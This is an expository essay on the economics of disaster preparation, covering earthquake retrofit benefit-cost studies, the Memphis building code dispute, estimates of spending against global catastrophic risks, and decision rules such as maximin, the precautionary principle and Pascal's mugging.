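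The last row adds the value of lives saved. Government economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay, or say they would pay, for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. If each earthquake had a one in ten chance of killing a resident whom the retrofit would have saved, and the yearly chance of an earthquake were 0.5%, this would add $5,000 a year to the retrofit's benefits, more than three times the saving in property. The retrofit would then be worth its cost at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%. With the US Department of Transportation's 2021 figure of $11.8 million per life, it would barely be worth its cost at 7% as well.

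In the second row, the value of the building and its contents grows by 2% a year, while the owner still pays for the retrofit only once. The retrofit is then worth its cost at either discount rate. The same applies to whole societies. Earthquakes cost more than they used to because there is more to destroy, so protection with a fixed or falling price becomes better value as a country grows richer. The loss from an asteroid impact, for example, grows with the world economy while the telescopes and rockets used for defence improve. This reasoning is much weaker for dangers from technology, because growth makes engineered diseases easier to produce and the cost of restricting a technology rises with its value. Growth may also be a reason to buy protection later, when it will be worth more.

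### What studies of real measures find

The largest attempt to calculate such ratios for the United States is the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), which follows the institute's 2005 study for Congress. A team led by the engineer Keith Porter estimated future losses with and without each measure, including property damage, the cost of living elsewhere during repairs, lost business, deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. For buildings stronger than the code requires, the team modeled step-by-step increases in strength in each county and stopped when the next step would cost more than it saved.

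The results for earthquakes below come from the summary, *Mitigation Saves* (2020). The last column divides the property savings alone by the cost.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Ratio | Property alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's new buildings, 2018 codes instead of 1990 codes | $0.6 billion | $7 billion | 12:1 | 5:1 |
| One year's new buildings, stronger than the 2015 code | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | 4:1 | 1.3:1 |
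| Retrofits of homes | $25 billion | $330 billion | 13:1 | 6.6:1 |
| Federal grants, 1993–2016 | $2.2 billion | $5.7 billion | 3:1 | 0.7:1 |

The grants went mostly to public buildings and would have lost money if protecting property were their only benefit. Their largest benefit, $1.9 billion, was keeping services running after an earthquake. Returns on home retrofits varied widely. Strapping a water heater to the house frame, which prevents fires, returned $24 for each dollar, while strapping down a television returned $2. Strengthening the weak ground floor of an apartment block cost about $9 per square foot and returned $12 for each dollar.

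These ratios are averages over places where the measure makes sense, so they are little help in judging other places. The 4:1 figure covers only the roughly 400 counties where building beyond the code pays. In the other 2,700 or so, the code minimum was already the best choice. The 12:1 figure compares new codes with those of 1990, as ENR, a construction trade magazine, explained when an earlier edition came out. A city that updated its code ten years ago would therefore gain less from updating it again.

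The benefits are also modelled, since most of the earthquakes in question haven't happened. The researchers discounted them at the cost of borrowing, a rate well below 7%. Moving from 3% to 7% nearly halves the value of 50 years of savings. That would leave the ratios of 12 and 13 far above 1 but bring the grants much closer to breaking even. The National Institute of Building Sciences lists as an open question whether a 7% rate makes "economic and ethical sense".

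The National Institute of Building Sciences says that the International Code Council, which publishes the model building codes, and an insurers' research institute helped fund earlier editions. It says the funders supplied data and expertise but did not influence the findings. Researchers at NIST, the US government's standards agency, have identified gaps in the measurements needed for a complete analysis of buildings designed for quick recovery.

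### Should Memphis build like California?

How much preparation is worth paying for can depend heavily on local conditions, as it does in Memphis, Tennessee. The city is near the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced several large earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12 and none since. Around 2003, officials in the region were considering a new national building code that would have required new buildings to resist earthquakes about as well as those in southern California.

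Seth Stein, the critic of hazard maps, opposed the change with Joseph Tomasello, a Memphis engineer, and another colleague. Builders were spending about $2 billion a year in the Memphis area, and the three estimated that the code could raise that by 10% or more, adding over $200 million a year. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put the expected annual loss from earthquakes in Memphis at $17 million. By these estimates, even a code that prevented all the damage would have cost more than ten times what it saved.

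By FEMA's figures, a single building in Memphis had an expected yearly loss of 388 dollars per million dollars of building value. Over 50 years that is 1.9% of the building's value before discounting, or about 1% at a 3% discount rate. An owner who counts only property losses should not pay more than that for protection, even if the code prevented all damage. In San Francisco the yearly loss was 3,168 dollars per million, which is 15.8% over 50 years, or about 8% after discounting.

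Stein and his colleagues thought even the $17 million was too high, because FEMA had relied on the US Geological Survey's hazard maps. The maps assumed that the largest earthquakes would reach magnitude 8, while newer research put those of 1811–12 in the low 7s. USGS also assumed a constant rate of one large earthquake in about 500 years, which gives a 10% chance in 50 years. Two common models based on the buildup of strain gave only 0.4% and 0.01%, because 1812 was so recent. With only three dated earthquakes to go on, Stein's group declined to choose a figure and called the chance simply "low". Stein later argued that satellite measurements showed no sign of the ground warping before another great earthquake, and called California codes in the Midwest "a colossal waste of money", according to Scientific American's *Is Money Wasted Preparing for a Major Midwest Quake?*

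Arthur Frankel, who led the USGS mapping project, replied the same year in *Comment on "Should Memphis build for California's earthquakes?"* (2003). He objected that the critics had ignored research behind the maps and that their comparison of costs and benefits was unrealistic, but he did not offer a better one. In 2004 he argued that the hazard at New Madrid can be greater than at San Francisco for shaking with a yearly chance below 1 in 500. *Comment on "How can seismic hazard around the New Madrid seismic zone"* (2005) quotes this conclusion.

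The two sides disagreed less about this than it seems. Large earthquakes are much rarer at New Madrid, but the old, hard rock of the Midwest carries shaking farther, so a magnitude 6 there shakes buildings about as hard as a magnitude 7 in California. Over 2,500 years, the period the new code used, both places can expect several violent earthquakes. Stein's group accepted that a structure lasting 2,500 years might face similar risks in either place, but objected that ordinary buildings last about 50 years. They proposed designing for the shaking expected once in 500 years instead. But where earthquakes are rare and violent, the 500-year shaking may be mild, while the shaking from a rarer earthquake is very severe. A Memphis building designed for the milder level could collapse in one of those rarer earthquakes.

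Memphis partly adopted Stein's position. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, California law required hospitals to strengthen their buildings, rebuild or close. In January 2008 Tomasello wrote to a mailing list of earthquake specialists, estimating that compliance would cost up to $110 billion, while expected earthquake damage to the buildings over 50 years was about $7.6 billion. Frankel (2008), in *The balance*, replied that because of Tomasello and Stein, Memphis now allowed some ten-storey buildings to have 45% less design strength than its old code had required. He added that the new design level was well below the shaking expected from a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes, and suggested that Tomasello tell the people of Memphis and ask their opinion.

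Neither argument settles whether the extra strength is worth its price. Tomasello's calculation leaves out the patients inside the hospitals and the people who would need the hospitals after an earthquake. Helping the second group was the largest benefit of the federal grants. Frankel's reply concerns only how hard the ground might shake.

The most important disagreement was over cost. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, adopted the national guidelines in 2012. A 2013 study for NIST priced six typical Memphis buildings under different codes and estimated that the national code added roughly 1% or less to the cost of building under the city's older code. Tomasello continued to estimate an added cost of 10 to 15% for houses, and the county later considered an ordinance to relax the rules for them.

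Whether the code is worthwhile depends on how much it adds to construction costs, as a rough calculation shows. Engineers have estimated that a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes could kill more than 3,500 people in the Memphis area. One such disaster every 500 years would cause an average of seven deaths a year, a loss of $70 million at $10 million a life. Adding FEMA's $17 million brings the annual total to $87 million. If the code eventually prevents half of that, it saves about $43 million a year. That is about twice its cost if it adds 1% to $2 billion of construction, and about a fifth of its cost if it adds 10%. This calculation overstates the code's benefit because replacing the city's old buildings would take decades and because the constant rate of one disaster in 500 years may be too high.

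A benefit-cost ratio above 1 shows that a measure is better than doing nothing, but not that it is the best use of the money. Stein's group argued that the same sum spent on flu shots, defibrillators or safer roads could save many more lives, and that a school district that strengthens its buildings can hire fewer teachers.

### From buildings to global catastrophes

Some economists, lawyers and philosophers apply the same method to disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued for it in Project Syndicate a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year. Even at $100,000 a life, a hundredth of the usual American figure, the expected loss is $250 million a year, far more than warning sirens and public education cost. Posner thought governments neglected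 such measures partly because politicians seldom stay in office long enough to be held responsible.

Posner's other example was asteroids. NASA was then spending $4 million a year to map those that pass close to Earth. He gave no probability, but Toby Ord's figure of 1 in a million per century implies an average of about three American deaths a year, a loss worth some $33 million. If mapping and the ability to deflect an asteroid could remove most of that risk, a budget several times NASA's would have been justified, even counting only American lives.

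Shulman and Thornley carry out the calculation in detail for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They then list measures the US government could take, such as better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They estimate that the whole list would cost under $400 billion over ten years.

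Shulman and Thornley's central assumption is that the list would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, this would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points and prevent about 181,500 expected deaths in a population of 330 million. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the government's range, which makes the benefit worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, it is worth $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

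No one has measured the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and judge whether the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious inputs, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk the two assume. If the risk were a tenth as large, the measures would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe. The 2022 forecasting tournament found almost tenfold disagreements between specialists and superforecasters.

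Most of the budget has a firmer basis. AI accounts for more than half of Shulman and Thornley's total risk but only about 3% of their itemised costs, and nearly all the rest would go to preventing pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. Like the case for earthquake codes, this argument rests on an event that has happened, and it doesn't depend on predictions of human extinction.

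### How large a share of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a society should be willing to spend, rather than pricing a list of measures. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the yearly output per person of $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

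The value of avoiding the whole risk is only the upper limit. The right sum also depends on how far spending lowers the risk, and Jones's rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

spending = (effectiveness) × (risk) × (value of a life)

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value, and assumes a risk of 1% and a value of $10 million per life. Multiplying the three gives $1,000 a person, or 1.8% of a year's consumption.

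Jones then builds a full model. If nothing is spent, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's national output would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade. Across 10 million runs with randomly drawn inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1%. In a third of the runs it is best to spend nothing, usually because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

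The 15.8% does not follow from these inputs. Spending that share of income for ten years would come to about $134,000 a person and, in the model, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. Even the first dollar spent would return less than a dollar, so with these inputs the country should spend nothing. The likely cause is that the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption. The average of 8.1% has the same fault.

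With consistent units, the model does justify heavy spending if the risk is larger. At a 5% risk of extinction, close to the median answer in some surveys of AI researchers, it would justify spending about 8% of output a year. The rule of thumb is also still plausible if the $1,000 is read as a total for the decade. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about $1,200 per American, so two quite different methods give similar sums. Both methods depend on a guess about how much the spending would achieve.

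### What the calculation leaves out

Benefit-cost analysis adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A landlord may pay for a retrofit that mostly protects the tenants, and losing a dollar usually hurts poor households more than rich ones. The result also depends on whose lives are counted. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their main figures, and about 80% of the years of life saved would belong to people already alive. They deliberately leave out the value of future generations. A government that treated the absence of all future people as an overwhelming loss would have to accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would reject that.

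The method also treats all losses with the same expected value alike. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10 million people counts the same as the certain loss of 1,000, although a country could recover from the second and perhaps not from the first. Many people would pay more to avoid the larger disaster, but a simple expected loss doesn't reflect that preference. The figure for the value of a life is also limited, because economists derive it from choices about small risks, such as taking a more dangerous job for higher pay. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of about 5 in 10,000 for each person, which is fairly close to that range. Multiplying by $10 million becomes less reliable for larger risks, such as 1% (100 in 10,000), because nobody can pay more than everything they have to avoid them.

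## When the loss is extreme or the chance is unknown

The benefit-cost method needs a probability and a price for each loss. An economist can supply both, at least roughly, for an apartment building near a known fault. The method gives no answer if nobody can estimate the probability, and it can justify spending nearly everything if the possible loss has no upper limit. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed other rules for these situations, but critics have found serious faults in most of them.

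### Acting without a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chances can be measured, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Many real problems fall in between. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls uncertainty "bounded" when experts know, for example, that a chance lies between 1% and 5% but cannot be more exact.

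Bounded uncertainty is often manageable. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it whatever the exact figure. Similarly, an apartment owner in the Nankai Trough region with the same costs as in the retrofit example could go ahead without deciding which of the two official earthquake models is right. At a 3% discount rate, the work would pay for itself under either model, though only just under the lower one.

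When even the bounds are unknown, one old suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result does depend on how one lists the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%, but adding "minor trouble" lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33%.

People also mistake assumptions for estimates. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) traces one case in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*. The Stern Review, a British government review of climate economics, had assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction to work out how much weight to give future generations. In a 2016 report, the Global Priorities Project wrote that the review had "suggested" this chance, and concluded that human extinction was over five times likelier than a road accident to kill the average person. *The Atlantic* based an article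 on the comparison. Both publishers issued corrections after a blogger checked the source.

Some economists deny that unknown probabilities exist. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies this to officials, who cannot avoid choosing and so always bet on some probability. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors. A choice shows how likely a danger would have to be for the choice to make sense, but it isn't evidence that the danger is that likely.

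### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is. Some versions are much stronger than others. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak one, under which governments facing a threat of serious or permanent environmental harm may not postpone cost-effective measures merely because the science is unsettled. Governments can still weigh the costs of acting. Japan's earthquake committee applied a similar idea when it recommended emphasising the higher range of estimates for the Nankai Trough.

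The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and it requires the person who proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. A 1994 European conference on the seas went further, holding that if the worst case is bad enough, even a small doubt about safety should stop an activity. The legal scholar Richard Stewart classifies such rules. Some only permit regulation under uncertainty, others require a margin of safety or the best available technology, and the strictest ban an activity until its promoters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

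The weak version of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute. Households, for example, buy smoke alarms without proof that their houses will burn. The weak version gives little help, though, in deciding how much to spend or which measure to choose. The strong versions seem to answer those questions but are disputed.

### Choosing by the worst case

A more exact rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a disaster would cost a town $1 billion, but the town can spend $10 million on defences that would cut the damage to $100 million. The table gives the town's losses in millions of dollars.

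| Choice | Loss without a disaster | Loss with a disaster | Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | Expected loss at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Build defences | 10 | 110 | 10.1 | 15 |

Under maximin, the town should build even if the chance is one in a billion, because a loss of 110 is better than a loss of 1,000. Under expected value, it should build only if the chance is above about 1.1%, so the two rules give different answers at 0.1%.

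The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice. The people choosing must have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, so that maximin would not require guarding against fantasies. He illustrated this with a choice between one option that brings either $100 or a bullet and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take the second.

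In the town's case, the first condition fails if the chance is known to be 0.1%. If estimates range from 0.1% to 5% and nobody can choose among them, Gardiner's rule favours building, provided the town would hardly miss the $10 million. A town with a yearly budget of $12 million would miss it badly, so the second condition would fail.

Maximin also fails if the defences might not work. The worst case after building is then a loss of $1,010 million, which is worse than the worst case of doing nothing, so a town following maximin would not build. Phillips-Robins raises a related problem about pandemics, where no policy rules out the worst outcome, so officials cannot use maximin to choose precautions. The rule works best for measures that reliably remove the worst case, which few measures against large disasters do.

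*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. One is that the chances are unknown, so a cautious person assumes that they are unfavourable. The other is that people may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the chances. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the second has a slightly smaller expected loss. This preference, which explains why people buy insurance, justifies paying somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, but not an unlimited amount.

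### Precautions carry risks too

The most influential attack on the strong versions came from Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that a rule against any action that might cause serious harm forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A government that requires years of tests before it allows a new medicine protects people from hidden side effects, but some patients will die waiting for a drug that would have saved them.

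Sunstein thought that the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses more than forgone gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

The strength of the objection depends on the measure. Bolting a house to its foundation creates no new danger except that the money can't be spent on something else. The strong principle clearly requires the owner to bolt the house, but it sets no limit on further strengthening. The objection is much more serious for a measure that blocks something valuable, such as a medicine, or that might itself cause a catastrophe.

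Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, later defended a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In some cases the probabilities are really unknown. Rules of this kind have since won more supporters, according to Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*.

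By 2024 Sunstein had narrowed the use of maximin further. He wrote that it makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and choosing the safer option gives up little. His counterexample is a new technology that might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it, which is absurd for a country that can easily absorb the loss. He also remarked that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, two favourite examples of maximin's supporters, now look badly out of date. This is a reason to distrust confident lists of catastrophic technologies, though such lists can also omit real dangers.

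### Losses without a ceiling

Losses with no limit pose a different problem, even when people can give probabilities. The heights of American men cluster around 5 feet 9 inches, and nobody is 9 feet tall. But extreme pandemics, wars and earthquakes are much more common than a bell-shaped curve would predict, so statisticians say that their sizes have fat tails.

When a distribution has a fat tail, rare extreme events can dominate the average, as the Gutenberg-Richter relation shows for earthquakes. With each step up in magnitude, the energy of an earthquake rises about 32-fold while frequency usually falls only tenfold. Magnitude 8 earthquakes therefore release about three times as much energy in an average year as magnitude 7 earthquakes, and magnitude 9 earthquakes about three times as much again. If the relation continued upwards forever, the average yearly energy would be infinite. It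 is finite because faults have a limited length, which limits how large an earthquake can be.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked what happens if nobody can set such a limit. Scientists must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate fattens the tail of the distribution, and more data reduces this effect without removing it. Weitzman also assumed, as many economic models do, that losing consumption hurts people more and more as they approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, there is no upper limit on how much society should give up today to be a little better off in the worst futures, a result he called the dismal theorem.

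The expected harm is infinite only if the harm has no maximum and the chances shrink no faster than the harm grows. As a simplified example, suppose that losing 90% of consumption counts as a harm of 9, losing 99% as a harm of 99, and losing 99.9% as a harm of 999. If the chances of these losses are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, they add 0.090, 0.099 and 0.0999 to the expected harm. Every further step adds about 0.1, so the total grows forever. If each loss is instead a hundred times rarer than the one before, the steps add 0.090, 0.0099 and 0.001, and the total settles just above 0.1.

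William Nordhaus (2010), a Yale economist who pioneered models of climate costs, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on both the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk. He particularly objected to the idea that harm has no maximum. Suppose that spending $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that would otherwise reduce consumption to zero. Under the usual formula, the world should pay however small the chance of a collision, even one in a billion billion. Nobody behaves like this, and people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards.

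Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that the expected loss is infinite. It does not restore ordinary benefit-cost analysis, because the result depends on the maximum loss an economist chooses. In the example above, raising the maximum from 99% to 99.9999% roughly triples the expected harm, from 0.19 to about 0.59. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

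The chance of extreme warming depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. A common estimate gives a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than 5°C. If the distribution is bell-shaped, warming above 6°C is very unlikely. If it has a fat tail, Phillips-Robins reports, the chance of warming above 10°C is more than 1%. The evidence does not yet show which is right, so he advises officials to treat the results of such calculations as a guide to direction rather than as exact answers.

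This problem rarely arises in earthquake planning. A rupture of the Hayward Fault might cost more than $82 billion, which would be severe for the Bay Area but a small fraction of annual US output. Engineers may misjudge the largest earthquake a fault can produce, as Japan's experts did before 2011, but no plausible earthquake would bring a large country's consumption close to zero.

### Several catastrophes at once

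A government that faces one catastrophic risk usually faces others. Sunstein imagines a society with 10, 20 or 1,000 catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, each of which it could remove at a high price. If it followed maximin, it could spend so much on them that it had no money left for less extreme dangers that are 90% likely.

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that the problem remains even when the probabilities are known and each measure passes a benefit-cost test. Each catastrophe may be worth averting alone even if averting all of them is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society faces five equal and independent catastrophes. It would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to be rid of any one of them, and the measure against each costs 15%. In their model, with a common assumption about risk aversion, each measure adds 0.25 to a benefit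 index that starts at 1 and multiplies remaining consumption by 0.85. The society is better off than if it did nothing when the index times the remaining share of consumption is above 1. The result is about 1.06 for one measure and 0.998 for all five.

| Catastrophes averted | Benefit | Consumption left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 85% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 72% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 61% | 1.07 |
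| 4 | 2.00 | 52% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 44% | 0.998 |

The best policy is to avert two of the five catastrophes. Averting all five is slightly worse than averting none, because each payment makes the society poorer and so makes the next payment hurt more. The effect depends on the size of the sums; if each measure cost 0.15% of consumption and was worth 0.2%, the society should buy all five. The finding therefore matters little for earthquake codes or water heater straps, but it matters a great deal for any argument for spending a tenth of national income to prevent one catastrophe if that argument leaves out the others.

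### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Even a very unlikely loss can have a large expected value if the loss is large enough. Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction was $600 trillion. On that estimate, a measure that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million, and it may have a higher expected value than a clean-air programme that would almost certainly save thousands of people.

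Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward of any size you like. Even if you think he is almost certainly lying, a large enough promised reward makes the expected value of handing over the wallet positive. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, compares worries about human extinction to this kind of reasoning and recommends planning for recovery instead. Its argument depends on the claim, made without evidence, that people could never build anything capable of killing everyone.

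Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently great outcome is always better than a certain modest one. This view is harder to reject than it looks. Phillips-Robins starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99.999% chance of saving a million. Nearly everyone prefers the second. The next option offers a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, and it seems better still. After about 460,000 such steps the chance is below 1%, and after about two million it is below one in a billion. Someone who rejects the last option has to say at which step the trade became bad.

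One reply is that extraordinary promises deserve less belief. A claim that a policy will save ten lives is plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. If belief falls faster than the promised benefit grows, a bigger promise has a smaller expected value, and there is no reason to pay the mugger. This reply works against invented claims but less well against a danger with a known mechanism, such as nuclear war.

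Others propose ignoring chances below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day. But almost any danger falls below a threshold if it is measured over a short enough period. The 51% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the Bay Area within 30 years is about 1 in 15,000 per day. A resident who applied Buffon's threshold every morning would never prepare, although she has an 85% chance of experiencing such an earthquake in an 80-year life. A threshold makes sense only when applied to the whole period in which a preparation would be useful.

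The objection clearly does not apply to the earthquake case when the chance is measured over that period, because the event is likely, the loss is limited, and the measures have a large effect, such as the 60% cut in damage from the retrofit. For the same reasons, earthquake codes are no evidence that people should pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion disaster. Many predicted catastrophes fall between these two cases. The estimates of extinction from AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 0.38% and 3% by 2100, are not tiny by the standards of ordinary insurance, and the main objection to them is that they may be unreliable. A single project might still change such a chance by only a minute amount, and then the charge of fanaticism applies to the project.

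In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the stakes may be smaller than advocates suppose. His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. At a risk of 20%, this is only four centuries, because humanity would probably not survive for long. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* centuries, so removing all of it is worth only one century.

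High estimates of the danger therefore do not by themselves make prevention enormously valuable, but they do if the danger will soon pass. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth about 20 centuries of human survival. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass. His argument does not affect the case Shulman and Thornley made for protecting people who are alive now.

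### The possible and the probable

The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, criticizes planning for the worst. He distinguishes probabilistic thinking, or asking how likely a harm is, from "possibilistic" thinking, or asking what could go wrong. Possibilistic thinking excludes no danger, because anything could go wrong. Once people accept it as a guide, Furedi argues, a lack of evidence no longer counts against a danger and can even seem to confirm it. He cites the American case for invading Iraq, in which officials argued that they could not wait for final proof.

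Furedi's main example is the millennium bug. Experts and officials spoke of "unknown unknowns", and predictions about a technical fault grew to include famine, social collapse and the reign of the Antichrist. Furedi notes that firms selling repairs were among those who warned most loudly, although many people with nothing to sell were just as worried. In his view, precaution turned a technical problem into an apocalyptic threat, at a colossal cost.

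Defenders of the precautionary principle can answer that they never meant it to cover every conceivable harm. The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars of the principle agree that a harm must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched one, as Gardiner's condition also requires. This answer is only useful with a good test for what is realistic. The test can draw on physics for climate change, but for a technology that does not yet exist it may depend on which experts one trusts.

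Y2K itself offers a better reply to Furedi. A programmer could set a test machine's clock to 1 January 2000 and see whether the payroll program still worked. Such a test gave evidence about a mechanism, which is more than a bare possibility even though it is not a probability drawn from past cases. The predictions of famine required thousands of separate failures to spread faster than people could repair them, and no test could show that this would happen. Furedi's criticism of those predictions is fair, but it does not show that the repairs were a mistake.

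### How American agencies and courts treat small risks

American law has no single rule for when a risk justifies regulation. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the agency had not first found a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour might be. In the same year a federal appeals court upheld strict limits on lead in the air, under a law that requires an adequate margin of safety. The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference.

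Agencies may also sometimes treat a small, uncertain risk as zero. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assume, when licensing reactors, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment.

The main guide for new regulations is a White House document called Circular A-4. Its 2003 version said that agencies could postpone a decision while they gathered more data, but that delay has costs too. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that agencies had published no benefit-cost assessment of pandemic mitigation or of regulating hostile AI, and that some of the government's climate models left out extreme warming. He proposed that agencies estimate such risks in numbers, even roughly, and stop dismissing a risk only because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. He also proposed requiring them to explain in words why a measure is sensible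 whenever the benefit-cost result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

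## When to start preparing

People who agree on the need to prepare for a disaster and on the budget may still disagree about whether to begin this year. The choice depends mostly on lead time and warning time. Lead time is how long a preparation takes to provide protection once people decide on it. Warning time is how long people have between the first sign they are willing to act on and the event. The five-step argument assumes that warning time will be shorter than lead time.

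### Lead time and warning time

Earthquake alert systems give people seconds of warning, which is enough time to get under a table but not to bolt a house to its foundation. The date of Y2K, by contrast, was fixed, so a bank that needed four years to repair its systems could safely have started in 1995.

Suppose an event has a constant 2% chance of happening each year, comes without warning, and takes ten years to prepare for. If work starts today, the chance that the event happens before preparations are finished is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

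| Work starts | Protection complete after | Chance the event comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 years | 18% |
| In 5 years | 15 years | 26% |
| In 10 years | 20 years | 33% |
| In 20 years | 30 years | 45% |

Delaying preparation by five years adds about eight points to the chance of being caught unprepared, even though the average wait for such an event is 50 years. If preparation takes ten years, a town that starts today still has an 18% chance of being hit before it finishes, unless someone finds a faster method. Finishing in five years would cut that chance to about 10%. Training engineers and buying land in advance may therefore be worth doing even if the town puts off the building work, because this shortens the time it will need once it decides to build.

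### When delay pays

If the chance of a disaster, the loss it would cause and the price of protection all stay the same, any measure worth buying is worth buying today. Delaying the $100,000 retrofit from the earlier example by a year saves $3,000 in interest at 3% but gives up $6,000 of expected savings. The comparison will be the same next year. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore has to identify something that will change.

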